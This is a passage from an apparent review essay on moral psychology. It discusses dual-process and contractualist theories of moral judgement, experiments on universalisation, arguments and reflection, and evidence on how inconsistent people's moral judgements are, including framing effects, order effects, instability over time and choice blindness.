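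This is a serious problem for anyone who reads D as a measure of a person's moral outlook, but less so for comparisons between experimental conditions. If load only made people careless, their answers would drift towards an even split, so approval would rise in a case where most people reject the push, whereas Greene's original theory predicts a fall. Researchers can check which happens without knowing how each person reached an answer. Greene and his co-workers have also never claimed that people must choose wholly by one process or the other. In another reply in 2023, Greene wrote that the theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgements.

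Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process account called psychological value theory. In this theory, a person facing a dilemma gradually gathers impressions of how much each option is worth and answers when one is far enough ahead. If the options are worth about the same, the person takes longer and is less consistent. The theory's explanation for why people are more reluctant to push a man than to throw a switch is that they start out closer to deciding against pushing, as if wrongly killing him would be a worse mistake than wrongly standing by. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times.

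Quinlan and Cohen apply the same idea to a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and his co-workers. People in a laboratory believed a machine was about to give five mice a painful but non-lethal shock, and they could press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. Only 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of people who read about the situation and said what they would do. Bostyn and his co-workers described the laboratory group as making more consequentialist decisions. Quinlan and Cohen think being in the room may just have made people readier to act, and the figures don't rule that out.

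A model that predicts both answers and response times improves on one that predicts only which group will be slower. But a starting point closer to inaction only describes people's reluctance to push, without explaining it. The reluctance might come from the emotional response that Greene proposed. The single-process theory would also have to explain why damage to two parts of the brain shifts people's answers in opposite directions. Perhaps ventromedial damage changes the starting point, while hippocampal damage changes how much people value the outcomes. The single process would then have two parts that look much like Greene's two systems. Researchers could test this by fitting the model to both patient groups' answers and response times.

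## What deliberation contributes to moral judgement

In most of the experiments on Greene's theory, deliberating means comparing one death with five. The woman on the train has other ways to think about her colleague. She may apply a rule, for example that whoever did an analysis should have their name on it. She may weigh outcomes, including what a complaint would do to the project. She may ask what would happen if everyone in the office felt free to accept thanks for other people's work, or whether she would have agreed if he had asked her beforehand. She may also remember presenting an intern's figures last year without naming him, and wonder whether that was any different. These ways of thinking use different information and can lead to different verdicts.

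Applying a rule can be hard because people must decide what it covers and which rule to follow when several conflict. Kumar and May point out in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that this leaves room for bias. People can read a principle strictly to condemn what they already dislike, or loosely to excuse what they want to do. Reasoning about cases can also weaken people's support for a principle. In a 2015 experiment by Zachary Horne and his co-workers, people tended to agree strongly that one should always do whatever saves the most lives. They agreed less after reading about killing one patient so that his organs could save five others.

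Weighing outcomes requires deciding how much each person's welfare counts, which arithmetic cannot determine. Few people give everyone equal weight, and the weights change with the setting. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils' needs well ahead of his parents' during the school day, and does the reverse when he visits his parents for the holidays.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, but neither rules nor outcomes easily explain why. In many countries staying at home is legal and common, and one vote almost never changes the result. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they call universalisation. The relevant number is how many people would do the act if they thought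 it permissible. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to.

The researchers tested the idea with threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse. John wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the other nineteen is interested. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his extra catch will harm no one, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook in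 the first version, and only 44% did in the second.

The researchers' model gives the probability that a person will call the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1/(1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all act, and U(0) is the total if nobody does. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient the person is when there is no difference.

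Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user of the hook gains 2 while the fish last, and that a collapse leaves each of the twenty people 5 worse off. Let τ be 0.04 and β be −2. If only John is interested, U(1) = 2, the exponent is 0.04(0 − 2) − 2 = −2.08, and the probability that someone calls his act acceptable is about 89%. If all twenty are interested, U(20) = −100, the exponent is 0.04(0 + 100) − 2 = 2, and the probability falls to about 12%. Someone who considered only what would actually happen would compare U(0) with U(1) in both versions, so the probability would stay at about 89%.

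Participants might instead have taken the restraint of the other nineteen as a sign of a local norm against the hook. A further experiment tested this by varying the consequences of widespread use while the others always avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. When more than five users would destroy the fish population, 51% of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when no number of users would harm it.

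Another possible explanation is that John is free-riding, since he enjoys a healthy lake only because others hold back. This fits both results, because he gains nothing from their restraint if they don't want the hook or if the hook can't harm the fish. It fits less well with a third experiment, in which John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. His business doesn't depend on fish, but approval was still lower when the fishermen were interested in the oil (42%) than when they weren't (71%). This result also counts against a common reading of Kant, on which an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it, because John's oil would serve his purpose just as well if everyone used it. Some participants may still have objected simply because he would be allowing himself something that others forgo.

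Most people in these studies did not universalise. When Levine and colleagues asked the same people to judge John's act with different numbers of interested parties, 55% always approved and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply around the point where the fish would begin to suffer. The researchers had excluded half of the original participants for failing questions about the story, so the share in the general population could be quite different.

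Kohlberg thought that only adults reasoned in this way, typically after some training in philosophy. To test this, Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to object if everyone else wanted a stone too. But of the 180 who heard both versions of such a story, 143 gave the same answer to each, and 26 of the other 37 changed their answer in the expected direction. This suggests that some children can universalise, though perhaps not many do.

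*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) classifies universalisation as slow thinking because it requires so much information about what other people want and the effects of their combined actions. This is plausible, but the fishing experiments did not test it by hurrying or distracting participants.

### Rules as substitutes for agreement

Universalisation, or asking what everyone could feel free to do, is one way to work out what everyone could agree to. In contractualism, a family of moral theories, an arrangement is right because everyone could agree to it. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups universalisation with virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines the deal that the people affected would strike. Someone who takes a cereal bar from a colleague's drawer because the colleague would surely say yes is relying on a virtual bargain, and so is a doctor who operates on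 an unconscious patient.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use agreement to explain rules and intuitions as well. They argue that, ideally, everyone affected by a choice would negotiate over it. This is rarely practical, so people use methods that take less effort and usually give a similar result. A method is "resource-rational" if it strikes a good balance between accuracy and effort.

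The ideal bargain differs from the outcome with the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would be unlikely to agree. A standard solution from the mathematician John Nash maximises the *product* of the two gains. An even split gives 5 × 10 = 50, while a split of four and six in either direction gives 48. Bargainers should therefore settle on five tokens each, although the total is then only $15.

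People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also settle many cases at once. Friends may reach an understanding about how much each other's interests count, then choose whatever does the most good by those weights. A couple may adopt a rule, such as that one of them collects the children on Wednesdays. Following a rule takes the least thought, because nobody has to predict a negotiation or its consequences, but rules give poor answers in unusual cases. A rule is worth having when the effort it saves outweighs the harm from those errors. A quick sense that something is not allowed could likewise be the stored result of past agreements, much as Cushman's stored values summarise past rewards. On this theory, "deontological" and "utilitarian" thinking are often two shortcuts to the same goal.

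The most distinctive evidence comes from a story in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Participants tended to find this acceptable if a large enough share of the money went to the neighbour. Only an imagined agreement with the neighbour would make the size of the share decisive, because a rule against altering other people's property would forbid the painting whatever the share, and the total of gains and losses would be the same whoever kept the money.

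The theory also predicts that people will think harder when a mistake would be more serious. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found this in two dilemmas in *Resource rational moral judgment*, where higher stakes led more people to use a more effortful method instead of a general rule. But anyone with limited time should think harder about important choices, whatever they are trying to achieve. Lieder, Cheung and Maier make a related objection in *What is Morality for?*, arguing that other moral theories could be combined with resource-rationality in the same way. For example, rules might be shortcuts to the best overall consequences, as Greene and others have proposed.

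Levine and colleagues accept that their theory leaves out some moral judgements, including condemnation of harmless incest and the sense of duty towards one's own children. The theory also has trouble with exploitation. If a worker will go hungry without a job and the employer can easily hire someone else, Nash's solution gives the worker very little, yet many people would call the resulting wage unjust. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds judgements about animals and people not yet born, neither of whom can bargain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes the claim that people choose among methods according to how much thinking they are able to do. Levine, Chater and colleagues revise the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. The theory's best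 evidence so far concerns people who could have talked to each other, like the two neighbours, and it is less convincing as an account of morality in general.

### Comparing one case with another

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar drew attention in 2012 to consistency reasoning, in which a person compares verdicts on two cases and asks whether any difference between the cases could justify judging them differently. This reasoning requires neither a general principle nor an imagined agreement.

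Kumar and May give the example of someone who thinks it is wrong to treat dogs cruelly but eats pork from factory farms. A friend points out that the pigs suffer too. He could keep both verdicts if dogs and pigs differed in some morally important way, so he suggests that dogs are intelligent. She tells him a story about an equally intelligent pig. He might then say that dogs are companions. She could test this by asking about a stray that has never been a pet. If he thinks cruelty to the stray would be just as wrong, companionship can't be the difference either. Once he runs out of differences to suggest, he has a reason to change one of his verdicts.

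The argument gives him no reason to change one verdict rather than the other. He could restore consistency by giving up pork or by deciding that cruelty to dogs is acceptable. He will probably keep the verdict he is more confident about, which is sensible only if his confidence is a good guide. Consistency reasoning resembles reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together, and has the same problem.

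People seem to compare cases when they judge trolley problems. Those who have just said that it is wrong to push the man are more likely to say that it is also wrong to throw the switch. Psychologists usually treat this as an irrational effect of question order, but Kumar and May think people are trying to treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* also mentions the optimistic view that comparing cases helps people cope when fast and slow thinking conflict. Trying to treat like cases alike would explain why people change their verdict on the switch, but it wouldn't show that the new verdict is better.

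### Experiments on arguments and reflection

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether a good argument could change people's minds about the story of Julie and Mark, the siblings who slept together. Some participants read a strong argument in the siblings' defence, which used evolution to explain away the automatic aversion to incest. Others read a weak one. Those who read the strong argument were more accepting of what the siblings did, but only if they had two minutes to think before answering. Because the quality of the argument mattered, the result suggests that people were not just going along with whatever they read.

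Corral and Rutchick (2023) tested whether arguments change people's judgements of the switch and footbridge cases. In four experiments, each with between 800 and about 1,000 participants, people read one of the two cases and rated from 1 to 7 how permissible the sacrifice was. Before rating it, some saw a list of arguments and ticked those they were considering. Arguments against throwing the switch lowered its ratings in all four experiments, while arguments for pushing the man reliably raised the ratings in only one. Arguments for the usual answers (that throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the man is not) made no difference, perhaps because people had already thought of them.

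Two minutes of waiting also had no effect by itself. But in the last experiment, people who read arguments against throwing the switch and then waited rated throwing it 3.7 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read the arguments and answered immediately. As in the incest study, extra time mattered when people had a new argument to think about.

Corral and Rutchick did not ask for people's opinions first, so some participants will have read arguments for a view they already held. Participants may also have guessed from a one-sided list which answer the researchers wanted. Such guessing is less likely to explain why a mixed list, with four arguments on each side, also lowered ratings of the switch in both experiments that used it.

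Another way to guide people's reasoning is the "veil of ignorance", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. People behind the veil choose an arrangement without knowing who they will be under it. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied this to particular dilemmas in 2019. In the footbridge case, a person who is equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the bystander pushes and a 1/6 chance if he doesn't. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total, people who first considered what they would want behind the veil gave more utilitarian answers to the ordinary version of the dilemma. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

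The veil can make people more impartial, but in this form it also leads them towards pushing the man, because anyone who wants to survive and assumes equal odds will prefer that. Thomson would object that the odds leave out the man's rights. The experiments show that people apply what they conclude behind the veil to the original dilemma, but not whether they should.

Thinking about reasons, by contrast, made people more sensitive to moral norms in three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. The researchers gave 48 dilemmas to 165, 249 and 503 people, telling some to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. They scored the answers with the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to consequences and sensitivity to moral norms separately.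 Thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to consequences in only one experiment. The time people took did not explain the increase in sensitivity to norms, and thinking about intuitions, which the third experiment tested separately, did not produce a similar increase.

This fits poorly with Greene's original theory, which linked controlled reasoning with utilitarian answers. But the researchers did not control which reasons participants considered. Participants may have looked for answers that were easy to justify, and "it would be a lie" is easier to state than a comparison of costs and benefits.

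Deliberation therefore seems to shift moral judgement in different directions. The veil of ignorance made people more utilitarian, reasons made them more sensitive to norms, and arguments against throwing the switch made them less willing to sacrifice one person for five. This may partly explain why experiments that simply encourage or hinder deliberation have found small average effects.

### Does reasoning mostly defend verdicts already reached?

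Some of these results also support Haidt's claim that people mostly use reasoning to defend their intuitions. With the mixed list, Corral and Rutchick's participants ticked more arguments for the usual answer than against it (about 2.1 to 1.6 in the first experiment). Opposing arguments had little effect on judgements about the footbridge case, where intuitions are usually stronger. A 2018 study by Matthew Stanley and his co-workers found that people tend to keep their first moral judgement after seeing reasons against it. The theory of Levine, Chater and colleagues even predicts some self-serving reasoning. For example, if two colleagues want the same office, the one who would lose under a seniority rule has more reason to question the rule.

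Studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and his collaborators found that professional ethicists, who reason about morality for a living, were no more likely than comparable people to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. This might seem to be further evidence that moral reasoning has little effect on behaviour, but Kumar and May reply that ethicists spend little time arguing about library books. The one clear exception in these studies was eating meat, which ethicists do argue about.

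People who already care about animals might be more likely to become ethicists, so this exception alone does not show that arguments work. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer found better evidence by randomly assigning students to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for charitable giving, then tracking what they bought with vouchers in the campus dining hall. Those who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks, and a later study replicated the result. The experiment measured the students' purchases, which they did not have to justify to anyone.

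Kumar and May also question how much moral dumbfounding shows. A student who says that what Julie and Mark did was wrong because incest is wrong has given a reason. The interviewer then asks for a reason for the rule itself, which even philosophers find hard to give. People are biased when they defend their own views, but they can reason well together if each looks for weaknesses in the other's case and both are willing to listen.

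One of their examples is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals and condemning homosexuality. She argued with opponents on Twitter for years and left the church in 2012. By her own account, she could take their arguments seriously only because some of these opponents were friendly and respectful, but she might never have changed her mind without the arguments. One person's memory is weak evidence about causes, but her account fits the experiments. People in them rarely changed their verdict by thinking alone, but sometimes did when someone else raised an objection and they had time to consider it.

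Haidt could reply that such objections work by triggering new intuitions, but the study of strong and weak arguments suggests that the quality of an argument can also matter. Haidt seems to be right about much of what people do when they have a strong intuition and are thinking alone, but wrong if he means that arguments almost never persuade by their merits.

### How reasoning can change later intuitions

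A person who has thought a question through does not have to do so again each time it comes up. Someone who universalises about the fishing hook ends up with a rule against using it, which she can remember and teach to her children. The children may later feel that using the hook is wrong without knowing about the threshold. An inference made repeatedly can also become automatic. The man who worried about pigs may eventually feel uneasy at the sight of bacon without going back over his friend's argument.

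Deliberation can also retrain intuitions by leading people to act in new ways, which bring new rewards that change their stored values. Suppose the woman on the train decides she was wrong to leave out the intern's name, and starts naming everyone whose work she presents. Each time, the person she names is pleased. After a while, leaving someone out may feel wrong before she has thought about it. Explaining her decision to colleagues could help too, because people often try to live up to reasons they have given to others.

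Changing attitudes to gay people may be an example on a larger scale. Kumar and May think that reasoning contributed to the change that Railton and Greene attribute to experience. On their account, many people saw nothing wrong with a friend or relative being gay, and concluded that they had no grounds for objecting to gay strangers either. They cite research that measured both stated attitudes and quick, automatic associations, and found that anti-gay bias fell by 33% over a decade. So intuitions can change a good deal within a generation, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from reasoning and how much from knowing gay people or living among others whose attitudes were changing.

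Experiments could test whether an argument changes people's quick reactions by giving some people only an argument and measuring those reactions weeks later. The dining-hall study comes closest, because it followed students for weeks. But its receipts can't show whether meat had become less appealing to the students or whether they had to remember the argument each time they chose a meal.

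## How inconsistent human moral responses are

People sometimes change their moral judgements even when they have learned nothing new. This is inconsistent, whereas changing a judgement because of a good argument is not. Suppose the woman on the train condemns her colleague on Monday and excuses him a week later, although nothing further has occurred to her. If the question has a correct answer, she was wrong on one of those days.

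Researchers use the word "inconsistency" for at least five things:

1. A person answers the same question differently at different times, as the woman does on her two Mondays.
2. A person's answer shifts with the wording or order of the questions, although the facts stay the same. This is a framing effect. A doctor might approve of an operation that 90 in 100 patients survive, but object to one that kills 10 in 100.
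3. A person judges two cases differently although they have no evident relevant difference. Two men drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a pedestrian who steps into the road. Many people blame him far more than the man who met nobody.
4. A person's preferences run in a circle. A hospital manager would rather fund a children's ward than a cancer unit, a cancer unit than a hospice, and a hospice than a children's ward.
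5. Two people disagree. The woman's friend may think that her colleague did nothing wrong.

People can disagree with each other even if each person's own views are consistent. Judging the two drivers differently is inconsistent only if the pedestrian's death makes no difference to how much blame a driver deserves, which is a moral question. Experiments can measure the other three without settling any moral question first.

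### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other would have a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% preferred the certain option. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option became "400 people will die", and only 22% of them preferred it.

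*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in either positive or negative terms. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). On a question that divides people evenly overall, that corresponds to about 61% choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other.

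The true gap is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, and many results lay just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests publication bias. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates for 93 missing results, the average fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 points (55% against 45%).

A 10-point gap means that at least 10% of people would answer differently under the other wording, but the share could be much higher. If the positive wording moved 30% of people towards the certain option and 20% away from it, the groups would still differ by only 10 points, even though the wording had changed half of the answers. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for overlooking this when it concluded from similar gaps that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change.

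Researchers must give both wordings to the same person to count how many people change their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgements was now stronger. Such experiments need a comparison group that sees the same wording twice, because some people would change their answer anyway.

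The average is also weak evidence about moral judgement in general. About 85% of the results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario came from the disease problem or a variation on it, such as one with a different catastrophe. In these problems, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and few moral decisions present that choice so explicitly.

The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the two wordings describe the same facts. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, they would be reasonable to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

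### Order effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read a pair of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. Philosophers know the standard cases and have practice in comparing them, which should help them resist framing effects. Some pairs were trolley problems, some resembled the two drunk drivers, and others compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own.

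The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. When the switch case came before the footbridge, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. When the footbridge came first, 46% did.

In a second study, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither. Throwing the switch averaged 3.2 when people judged it first, but 4.2 when they had just judged a case in which the bystander pushes someone in front of a runaway boxcar or drops him there through a trapdoor. Order therefore moved the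 average from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the push or drop changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

The researchers asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a settled opinion. This time, however, order did not affect the philosophers' endorsement of double effect, so the earlier result about principles is less secure.

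The philosophers also responded strongly to wording. In problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. This makes Mandel's explanation less likely, because people familiar with the problem would know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

If Kumar and May are right that people are trying to treat like cases alike, order effects may come from a reasonable habit. About 45% of participants rated the push and the switch the same when the push came first, compared with 24% when the switch came first. But the researchers chose the order at random, so whether people treated the two cases alike depended partly on chance.

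The study also found different judgements about similar cases. Participants rated pushing the victim worse (5.3 on average) than pulling a lever to drop him into the boxcar's path (4.5). In both cases the bystander deliberately uses the man's body to save five people. Railton might say that pushing him takes more callousness, but otherwise it is hard to see why using a lever should make the killing less bad.

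### Asking the same question again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, and then to judge them again about a week later. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make people less likely to remember the stories. On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. The rate ranged from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least, and the footbridge dilemma was fairly stable, at 10%. Many of the reversals were large, and the average change was 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. But 46% of people reversed none of their six answers, and another 33% reversed only one.

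People could have had good reasons for changing their minds during the week. To check this, the researchers repeated the questions a week later and asked the 241 participants whether thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds. Only 16% said yes, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two weeks. People who had reversed an answer once were also more likely to reverse it again, which would be surprising if an argument had persuaded them. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so the 19% is only a rough estimate.

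Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which are difficult by design, were about as stable as their answers to general moral statements in two questionnaires about moral values.

Two or three answers to the same question are too few to show whether someone is careless or torn. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the main study, 52 people saw the same six pairs of patients twice in each session, mixed in with many other pairs. Three of the six were easy because one patient was better placed on nearly every count. The other three were hard. One hard pair compared a patient who had waited longer and had an elderly dependant with a patient who would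 gain ten more years of life from the transplant.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's choices that went to the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible score was 50%. Average stability was over 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Stability varied a good deal between individuals, and across the group the rate of differing answers was closer to one in five.

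People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the changes. For one hard pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to facts such as years gained and time spent waiting, and used the weights to calculate a score for each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. Some may have thought that the patients had equally good claims, in which case choosing a different one on another day is not inconsistent, though it would still matter to the patients.

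The kidney study also helps separate inconsistency from disagreement. The group split 53% to 47% over the pair with the elderly dependant, and average stability was 86%. If everyone had tossed a coin, the split would have been about as even, but average stability would have been only about 60%, so most of the split came from people who steadily preferred different patients.

People in the study also seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The researchers trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from different sessions with the same person matched about 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for different people.

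However, even models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to reveal the rule exactly. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions may come from the method. The models used to compare different people were based on all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more accurate. The true difference between people's agreement with themselves and with others is therefore probably larger than 7 points.

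### Defending the opposite answer

In all these studies, people changed their own answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people would notice if someone else changed their answers. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with twelve moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

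The questionnaire was designed to secretly reverse the meaning of some answers. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

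Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement, and 69% missed at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers were reversed. They agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed about a third of reversals of the most extreme ratings.

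This phenomenon is called choice blindness. It supports Haidt's view that people readily give reasons for positions they did not reach by reasoning. But Hall and colleagues point out that it is also a problem for his account, because if a strong intuition lay behind each answer, the opposite statement should have felt wrong when people read it aloud.

The experiment does not show that people had no opinions. They saw what looked like a record of their own answer, and the experimenter summarised it for them ("so you do agree that…"). Most people have little reason to distrust such a record, and anyone who follows the news can think of arguments on both sides of government surveillance. If the reversed opinions had lasted, the experiment would be stronger evidence that people's views are shallow, but the researchers explained the trick at the end of each interview and did not test this.

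### A test for circular preferences

Circular preferences are harder to detect because they appear only when someone makes several choices. The closest evidence that people have them is that moral judgements can reverse when the question is asked differently. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People considered the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing worse when they judged the two side by side. Neither answer is circular by itself, but no single ranking of the two acts fits both.

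Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found much more consistent judgements when they asked the question in the same way throughout. They told 1,745 people about a war that one country was certain to win. That country could end the war sooner, and save soldiers on both sides, by bombing civilians. People chose how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice, and in most versions they could choose a compromise between no bombing and the maximum.

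The researchers then checked whether each person's choices could have come from a single ranking. Suppose a person chooses plan A over plan B, and plan B over plan C. If one ranking lies behind both choices, A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, so A must be at least as good as C. This property is called transitivity. If the person then says that C is better than A, the preferences run in a circle and no ranking fits them.

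The formal test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends this reasoning to longer lists of options. It assumes that a plan becomes better if it spares more people and costs no additional lives. Two of the scenarios in the experiment show how someone could fail:

- In one scenario, sacrificing all 2 million civilians would save 7 million soldiers. The person refuses to bomb anyone, so 2 million civilians live and no soldiers do. She must think this at least as good as saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving only 6 million.
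- In the other scenario, sacrificing all 3 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers. This time she sacrifices them all. She could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 2 million soldiers, so she must think that saving 6 million soldiers is at least as good as that, and therefore better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers.

She has now ranked sparing 2 million civilians both above and below saving 6 million soldiers. She refused to bomb when each civilian death would have saved 3.5 soldiers, but agreed to when it would have saved only two.

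Each person judged 21 such scenarios in a mixed order, then judged them again with a change in whether the soldiers had volunteered or whether the civilians had supported the war. Depending on the version, between 71% and 78% of people had no violations. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations, and almost none had zero.

Some people passed easily because they always gave the same extreme answer. The test was harder for the majority who made compromises, but about 60% of them had no violations either. The researchers also simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random mistake in 21 answers, and only about 39% of those had no violations.

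Passing the test does not prove that someone weighed the lives carefully. A person who always chose the plan halfway between the extremes would pass, or nearly pass, because that is the best choice for someone who ranks plans by multiplying the civilians spared by the soldiers saved. But this shortcut cannot explain why people, on average, chose to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, or why 78% changed some of their answers when the researchers changed who had consented to the war. Most of these changes also made sense. 69% of all participants never accepted more deaths in a group when it opposed the war or fought unwillingly than when it was willing.

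The researchers also think these results count against Greene's dual-process theory, even if, as Greene says, it allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), they argue that a theory must also explain why the compromises fit together so well.

The war study is compatible with the evidence of framing effects. Everyone answered similar questions in a similar format, so a participant could have one coherent ranking that day and a different one a week later, or after reading about lives saved rather than deaths. Guzmán and colleagues propose that people construct a ranking for the situation they face and then discard it.

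### How much inconsistency remains

People answer easy questions very consistently. In the kidney study, participants departed from their usual choice on such questions less than 1% of the time, about as often as occasional slips would explain.

On hard questions, slips explain only a small part of the instability. If people slip 1% of the time, two answers to the same dilemma will differ by accident about 2% of the time. That accounts for 2 of the 14 percentage points in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. People who said they had changed their minds account for at most another 3, which leaves about 9. Much of the remainder probably comes from people who were unsure or thought the options about equally good, since the kidney choices were least stable when the patients' scores were close. Nobody has measured how much of it this explains.

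Framing effects are harder to attribute to slips or uncertainty. Slips should be equally common under both wordings, so they cannot produce a consistent difference between the groups. Uncertainty may make people easier to sway, but someone who is unsure still has no reason to prefer the certain option just because the question is worded in terms of lives saved. On a question that divides opinion evenly, wording would change the answers of at least 10% of people after correction for publication bias, and at least 22% without the correction.

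A reasonable estimate is that irrelevant features of a moral question decide the answer for 10 to 20 percent of people when the question is hard, and for very few when it is easy. The estimate for hard questions could be too high for everyday life, because it relies mostly on the disease problem, which became famous for producing a large effect. It could also be too low, because it leaves out people whose answers shift in the unexpected direction in response to the wording.

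## Whether inconsistency undermines the authority of moral responses

If the wording or order of hard moral questions decides some people's answers, anyone who answers such a question has a reason to doubt their answer. Philosophers disagree about how many moral beliefs this doubt should cover. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applies it to every moral intuition. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene apply it mainly to intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, while some of their critics would limit it to a few beliefs.

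### The argument from framing effects

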